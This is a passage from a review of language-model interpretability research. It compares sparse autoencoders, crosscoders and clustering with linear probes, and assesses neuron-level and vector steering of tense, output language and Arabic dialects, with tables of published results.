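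### Are autoencoders better in practice?

The best-known negative result is from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues' *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they selected the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, much as Probeless ranks neurons, and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations.

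To imitate a practical decision, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, first without the autoencoder probes and then with them. Under normal conditions, the autoencoder probes did best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on new data. Including them gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. On data that differed from the training set, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

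*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same gap on artificial activations, where the researchers knew which features were present, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain the earlier result. Linear probes had an average F1 score of 0.974 (1 is perfect), compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. Newer designs do improve on standard autoencoders. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a changed encoder raised the score for classifying text with a single feature from 0.667 to about 0.81, but this doesn't show an improvement over a probe trained on all the activations.

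*Position* (2025) replies that these tests measure the wrong ability. It argues that autoencoders may be worse at detecting known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's outputs. This is a reasonable defence, but it applies equally to clustering, which the QCRI group used to find the link between housekeeping and women. The relevant comparison for discovery is therefore between autoencoders and clustering.

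Garg, Yu and colleagues, including Sajjad, made this comparison in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) while testing their own method. For each text, they found the most influential word and looked up its cluster or its ten most active autoencoder features. They then removed the corresponding directions from the vector for the whole text and measured how much a classifier's accuracy fell. A larger fall suggests a more important concept. The table shows the relative fall for film reviews.

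| Model | Hierarchical clustering | Single-layer autoencoder | Cross-layer autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 28.6% | 74.7% | 50.3% |
| BERT | 6.0% | 10.6% | 43.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Across three datasets, clustering beat both autoencoders in 8 of 12 comparisons, including all six with Llama or Qwen. The autoencoders won the other four, all with BERT or RoBERTa. Language models rated the autoencoder's concepts slightly higher on average than those from clustering, 1.80 against 1.68, but the ratings varied so much that the difference means little.

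Garg and colleagues attribute the near-zero results to splitting, and they saw a similar failure with a publicly released autoencoder for Llama. Their procedure may also have contributed, because they removed the encoder's weights, which detect a feature, rather than the decoder's directions, which the autoencoder adds to rebuild the vector. They also measured the accuracy of a separate classifier rather than that of the language model itself.

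Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, compared autoencoders with a newer method, related to clustering, that assigns each token to one of about 400 learned vectors. Removing the assigned concept changed a Qwen model's confidence on film reviews by 0.296, compared with 0.058 for the autoencoder. But they kept only the strongest autoencoder feature for each token, which made the autoencoder work like a clustering method and removed its main advantage, the ability to represent a token with several features at once. They call the comparison complementary and do not treat the autoencoder as a direct baseline.

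These results give good reason not to assume that autoencoders are better, but they don't show that clustering is. A fairer test would remove decoder directions inside the model, let the autoencoder use several features, and match the size of the changes.

### The group's move to crosscoders

QCRI researchers have also adopted a form of sparse autoencoder. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Beyond the Leaderboard* to study what changed in Google's Gemma-2-9b-it after further training with SimPO, a method that trains a model towards answers people prefer. The SimPO version scored 20 points higher overall on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. After a correction for writing style, the overall gain fell to 15 points, and a 10-point gain in mathematics became a 12-point loss.

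The group first tried probes on small models, using about 100 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. The models did so well that it was hard to see differences between them. The researchers then turned to crosscoders. A crosscoder represents the activations of two models with one shared list z, but has a separate decoder for each model. Every latent j therefore has two directions, d₁ and d₂, and their lengths show how much each model uses it:

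Δ(j) = ½ · [(‖d₂‖ − ‖d₁‖) / max(‖d₁‖, ‖d₂‖) + 1]

A value of 0 means only the first model uses the latent, 1 means only the second does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. Boughorbel and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 20 of the models, with 114,688 latents and about 100 active at a time.

When the researchers compared the two models directly, they found no latents specific to either. They suggest that SimPO mostly adjusted existing behaviour rather than creating new internal representations. They then compared each model separately with the base model, which had no instruction training, and found 92 latents specific to the SimPO version and 113 specific to Gemma-2-9b-it. "Specific" here means absent from the base model, so the same concept could be on both lists.

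Claude 3 Opus described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and sorted the descriptions into categories. The paper's main results are changes in each category's share of the total. The counts below, which the paper does not report, are calculated from its published percentages. Those percentages fit totals of 112 and 89 latents.

| Category | Gemma-2-9b-it | SimPO version | Published change |
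|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 of 112 | 19 of 89 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 of 112 | 8 of 89 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 of 112 | 4 of 89 | +151.7% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 of 112 | 1 of 89 | −68.5% |

The safety increase thus comes from one extra latent in a smaller total. If the latents were independent samples, the difference in shares would be about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The number of latents is also a poor measure of ability, because one concept can split into several. The paper describes these changes as enhanced or diminished capabilities, but states in its limitations section that the analysis cannot definitively establish that they cause differences in performance. The direct comparison, in which the two versions barely differ, is more informative than the percentages.

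The group continued to use clustering in its work on speech models. In *From Words to Waves* (2025), Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues used K-Means with 600 clusters to compare BERT with HuBERT, which learns from audio, and with two models that handle both speech and text. BERT's clusters matched linguistic categories from the first layers, while the speech models' clusters did so only from the middle layers on. Some HuBERT clusters grouped words by sound, such as names beginning with the "j" sound in "John". After training for sentiment classification, HuBERT had mostly positive sentiment clusters, while BERT had a more even mix. HuBERT was also less accurate than BERT on negative sentences (87.5% versus 93.2%), but the researchers did not test whether this imbalance in its clusters was the cause.

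## Did controlling a model through its neurons carry over to large language models?

Neuron control carried over only in part. Researchers can switch the language a large model writes in by changing a selected group of its neurons or, in one reported case, a single neuron. For Arabic dialects, neuron control has worked less well than adding a direction to the whole activation vector, and a plain instruction in the prompt often works about as well as adding a direction.

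### Tense, number and gender in translation

The original claim that a model can be controlled through its neurons comes from work on small translation models. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018; conference version 2019), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues trained LSTMs on United Nations documents and studied the 500 neurons in the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence.

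To control tense, they first labelled the verbs in a set of English sentences and their Spanish translations, and matched each English word to its Spanish counterpart. For every neuron, they measured how well its activation on the English word predicted the tense of the Spanish word. They then took the best neuron or neurons, replaced the activation on each word they wanted to change, and let the model translate. A change counted as a success if the English word now matched a Spanish word in the desired tense. The replacement value was:

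α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's mean activation for the original property, and μ₂ is its mean for the target property. β must be negative to move the activation towards the target. Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.4 on present-tense ones. To change past to present, β = −1 sets the activation to the present-tense mean, 0.4, and β = −2 overshoots to 1.2.

| Change (English to Spanish) | Neurons changed | Best success rate |
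|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

At the best tense setting, translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points. Many of the failures were partial. When the researchers tried to turn 3,235 present-tense verbs into past tense, only 256 stayed in the present, while 1,363 matched a word with no tense. Values that were too large produced nonsense with the right grammar. Moderate values changed "The interested parties" to the singular "La parte interesada", but larger ones changed it to "Gran útil", roughly "great useful".

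Changing more than five neurons did not improve control of number or gender. Bau and colleagues suggest that the model spreads these properties over more neurons than it uses for tense.

The claim in Sajjad and colleagues' survey that controlling neurons can remove racial and gender bias goes well beyond these results. The survey cites the translation experiments and two studies by others, one that made GPT write about chosen topics and one that edited facts. None of the three, as the survey describes them, reduced racial bias, and Bau and colleagues controlled gender less well than any other property they tested.

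The gender experiment was also a poor test of debiasing. Bau and colleagues motivate it with Google Translate, which turned Turkish sentences with no gender into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". But they measured the grammatical gender of Spanish words. Most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model often had to pick a different noun to succeed, as when "partes" (feminine) became "partidos" (masculine). We can therefore learn little from the 21% about whether the method could stop a model from assuming that doctors are men.

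### From single neurons to directions

Most later work on control changes a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron. One method is to clamp a sparse autoencoder feature, which means holding it at a chosen strength. If the feature has direction d and current strength z, the researcher moves it to strength c like this:

h′ = h + (c − z)·d

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic brought this kind of control to wide attention in 2024 with features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

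A simpler method needs no autoencoder. The researcher averages the model's activations over texts with the desired property, subtracts the average over contrasting texts, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes:

v = mean(h | target) − mean(h | contrast)

h′ = h + αv

This is called a difference-of-means steering vector. The 2019 formula uses the same difference between two averages, but it does so for one neuron at a time and overwrites the neuron's activation instead of adding to it.

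AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with prompting and fine-tuning on English text. Prompting generally did best, according to the summary in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), and the AxBench paper's title reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, object that AxBench took its target concepts from descriptions of autoencoder features rather than from definitions of behaviour. But that choice should have favoured the autoencoders, unless many of the descriptions were wrong.

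Xu and colleagues built a benchmark with three levels of detail. For sentiment, the model might have to sound enthusiastic (level 1), use celebratory emphasis (level 2) or include the word "hooray" (level 3). A language model rated the answers from 0 to 4 on the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the researchers combined the three ratings. For Gemma-2-9B, the published scores average about 3.0 at level 1 for both difference-of-means vectors and a plain prompt. At level 3, the prompt scores 3.1 and the vectors score 0.1. RePS, a method that trains the vector on pairs of good and bad answers, scored higher than difference-of-means at level 3 but well below the prompt.

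A vector can therefore push a model towards enthusiasm but can hardly make it use a particular word. This limitation is relevant to the early claims about tense and number, which are also exact properties of particular words. Bau and colleagues changed the activations only on the relevant words, while these vectors act on the whole text.

### Neurons for whole languages

Output language is the property for which neuron control has the best record in large models. Researchers usually choose the neurons with a method called Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each feed-forward neuron, they count how often its activation is above zero in each language, then rescale these frequencies so that they add up to 1. The LAPE score is the entropy of the result:

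LAPE = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

A neuron that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in seven languages scores log 7, or about 1.95. A low score therefore indicates a specialized neuron. Unlike the QCRI group's probes, this method needs no classifier, only text sorted by language.

Tang and colleagues switched the output language by setting the source language's neurons to zero and the target language's neurons to their averages. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) compared this with adding the target-language averages to the current activations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in 21 languages and tried to force answers in each of the others. With the largest group of neurons they tried, and with the source language's neurons switched off, adding succeeded 55.4% of the time and replacing succeeded 42.8% of the time. Adding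 succeeded only 43.3% of the time when the source language's neurons were not switched off.

These groups are much larger than the one to five neurons used in the 2019 experiments. The largest group for German had 1,965 neurons. When the researchers turned off the English neurons, the model usually switched to another common language, such as Spanish or French.

*CLaS-Bench* is a larger comparison, with 70 questions in 32 languages. Its score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant the answer is. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

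| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 84.5 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Autoencoder features | 42.3 |

Steering with neurons worked almost as well here as steering with vectors, and both beat prompting. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers reported each steering method at its best settings but tried only two fixed wordings for the prompts. Steering also depends on how well the model handles the language. For Maltese, the vector scored 15.6 and the English instruction scored 68.7.

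The low score for probes is relevant to the QCRI group's early work. A linear probe could identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 on, but pushing activations along the probe's direction worked much less well than using the difference of means, so the best direction for recognizing a property isn't necessarily the best one for producing it.

The autoencoders' low score may be partly due to their training data. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia with others trained on the same amount of text from 21 languages. The multilingual ones gave better control of output language and better translations in Gemma-2-9B, but the gains in Llama-3.1-8B were smaller and less consistent. The paper says it still needs stronger comparisons with other steering methods, so it doesn't show that better autoencoders would match simple vectors.

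Autoencoder features can also affect what a model writes about a culture. In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) found features that responded to a culture even when they reworded the question. Removing these features made the model worse at tasks that depend on the culture, and steering the model along them changed the cultural knowledge it produced. They chose autoencoders because earlier "cultural neurons" often mixed knowledge of a culture with particular words.

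### The test on Arabic dialects

The closest test of the early claims is *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, by Kareem Elozeiri and six co-authors, including Dalvi and Durrani, who is last author. Arabic language models tend to answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, even when people write in a dialect. The researchers tried to correct this in two models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B. Durrani and Dalvi belong to the team that built Fanar.

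They used LAPE to compare Standard Arabic with the dialects of six cities. They selected neurons with LAPE scores in the lowest 1% that were also in the top 5% for activation frequency in at least one variety. These neurons made up less than 1% of the feed-forward units and were mostly in late layers. The dialects shared many of them with each other but few with Standard Arabic.

To steer with neurons, the researchers multiplied the activations of the target dialect's neurons by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. Larger factors made the text less fluent and coherent, and suppressing the neurons for Standard Arabic or other dialects did not consistently help. To steer with vectors, they took the average difference between matching sentences in the dialect and in Standard Arabic, and added a multiple of it at one layer while the model wrote its first 30 tokens.

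Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and authenticity of dialect. Two people per dialect rated answers on the same scales without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows the average of the three ratings when the prompt was in the dialect.

| Model and dialect | Rated by | Unsteered | Neurons | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | Gemini | 4.14 | 3.98 | 4.71 |
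| ALLaM, Egyptian | People | 3.70 | 4.11 | 4.23 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | Gemini | 3.36 | 3.77 | 4.39 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | People | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.63 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | Gemini | 3.18 | 3.03 | 4.45 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | People | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | Gemini | 2.94 | 2.58 | 4.06 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | People | 3.01 | 2.86 | 2.66 |

Gemini's ratings were significantly better for vector steering than for neuron steering in 38 of 40 tests across both models, four dialects and five measures. Neuron steering was significantly worse than no steering in 20 tests and significantly better in seven.

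People rated neuron steering more favorably than Gemini did. They thought it improved ALLaM's Egyptian, while Gemini's ratings showed a decline, and they rated neurons and vectors about equally for ALLaM's Moroccan. They found Fanar's vector-steered Moroccan more authentic but less fluent and coherent than the unsteered text. Gemini's ratings agreed well with people's on authenticity but poorly on coherence and fluency, so the averages based on Gemini probably overstate the gap between the two methods.

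Prompting was also a strong alternative to steering. The researchers told the model in a system message to answer in the dialect, and measured the result with ADI2, which multiplies the probability that a text is dialectal by the probability that it is in the right dialect. The instruction scored higher than vectors in six of the eight combinations of model and dialect. For ALLaM in Egyptian, ADI2 was 0.63 with the instruction, 0.51 with the vector, 0.47 with neurons and 0.31 without steering. On Gemini's average rating, vectors scored higher than the instruction in five of the eight combinations.

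Neuron steering and vector steering differed most when the prompt was in Standard Arabic. Neuron steering failed, with an ADI2 score of zero and the lowest possible authenticity rating. Vector steering produced dialect, though mainly in ALLaM, whose Egyptian answers scored 4.1 for authenticity, compared with 2.2 for Fanar's.

The researchers explain this by how little of the dialect direction the neurons cover. They calculated how much of the steering vector v lies in the space S that the selected neurons' output weights span:

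coverage = ‖projection of v onto S‖² / ‖v‖²

The result ranged from 5% to 21%, depending on the model and dialect. In ALLaM, the selected neurons covered 15%, while random sets of the same size covered about 11% on average. In Fanar, the figures were 7.5% and 4%. For Moroccan in ALLaM, the selected neurons were barely better than random ones (19.3% against 18.9%).

Low coverage is a plausible but unproven explanation for the failure. The steering vector v contains every average difference between the two sets of sentences, and the model may need only part of it to change dialect. Steering with only the part of v that the neurons cover would test the explanation directly.

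### Multiplying, setting and adding

The dialect study differs from the 2019 experiment in more than model size. It chose neurons by how selectively they are active, while Bau and colleagues chose neurons that predicted a property of the translated word. It also multiplied activations, whereas Bau and colleagues set them to a new value. The dialect study did not test autoencoder features.

The last difference may be important. Suppose a neuron's average activation on Egyptian text is 1.5 (the numbers are invented):

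| Current activation | Multiply by 2 | Set to 1.5 | Add 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Multiplying a neuron's activation has no effect when that activation is zero. LAPE selects neurons that are rarely active outside a few varieties, so many of the Egyptian neurons are probably near zero while the model writes Standard Arabic. This may partly explain why neuron steering could increase a model's use of a dialect but not start it. That explanation is an inference, because the researchers did not test setting activations directly or adding to them. The ADI2 scores are consistent with it, since neuron steering raised them most for Egyptian and Moroccan in ALLaM, the two cases where the unsteered model already wrote the most dialect.

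Two other studies show that the type of change can matter a lot, although both compare other changes with zeroing, not with multiplying. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) looks at attention heads in models that handle images and text. Setting the language-related heads to zero left Chinese answers in Chinese, but setting them to their averages for English, German or French switched the answers to that language. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), switching off up to 200 language neurons never made a model answer English prompts in Chinese, but adding a single direction to the residual stream did.

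*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports that changing one feed-forward neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B is enough to switch the model's output from English to Chinese. Liu added a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, which in this model has the same effect as setting the neuron's activation to a chosen value. Bau and colleagues did something similar in a much smaller, older kind of model.

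*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it found many language neurons but none "that controls the output language by itself". Both results can be true, because a neuron may be able to switch the language when a researcher changes its activation enough, even if many neurons together determine the language in ordinary use. English and Chinese are also much easier to separate than Egyptian and Standard Arabic, which share most of their spelling and much of their vocabulary.
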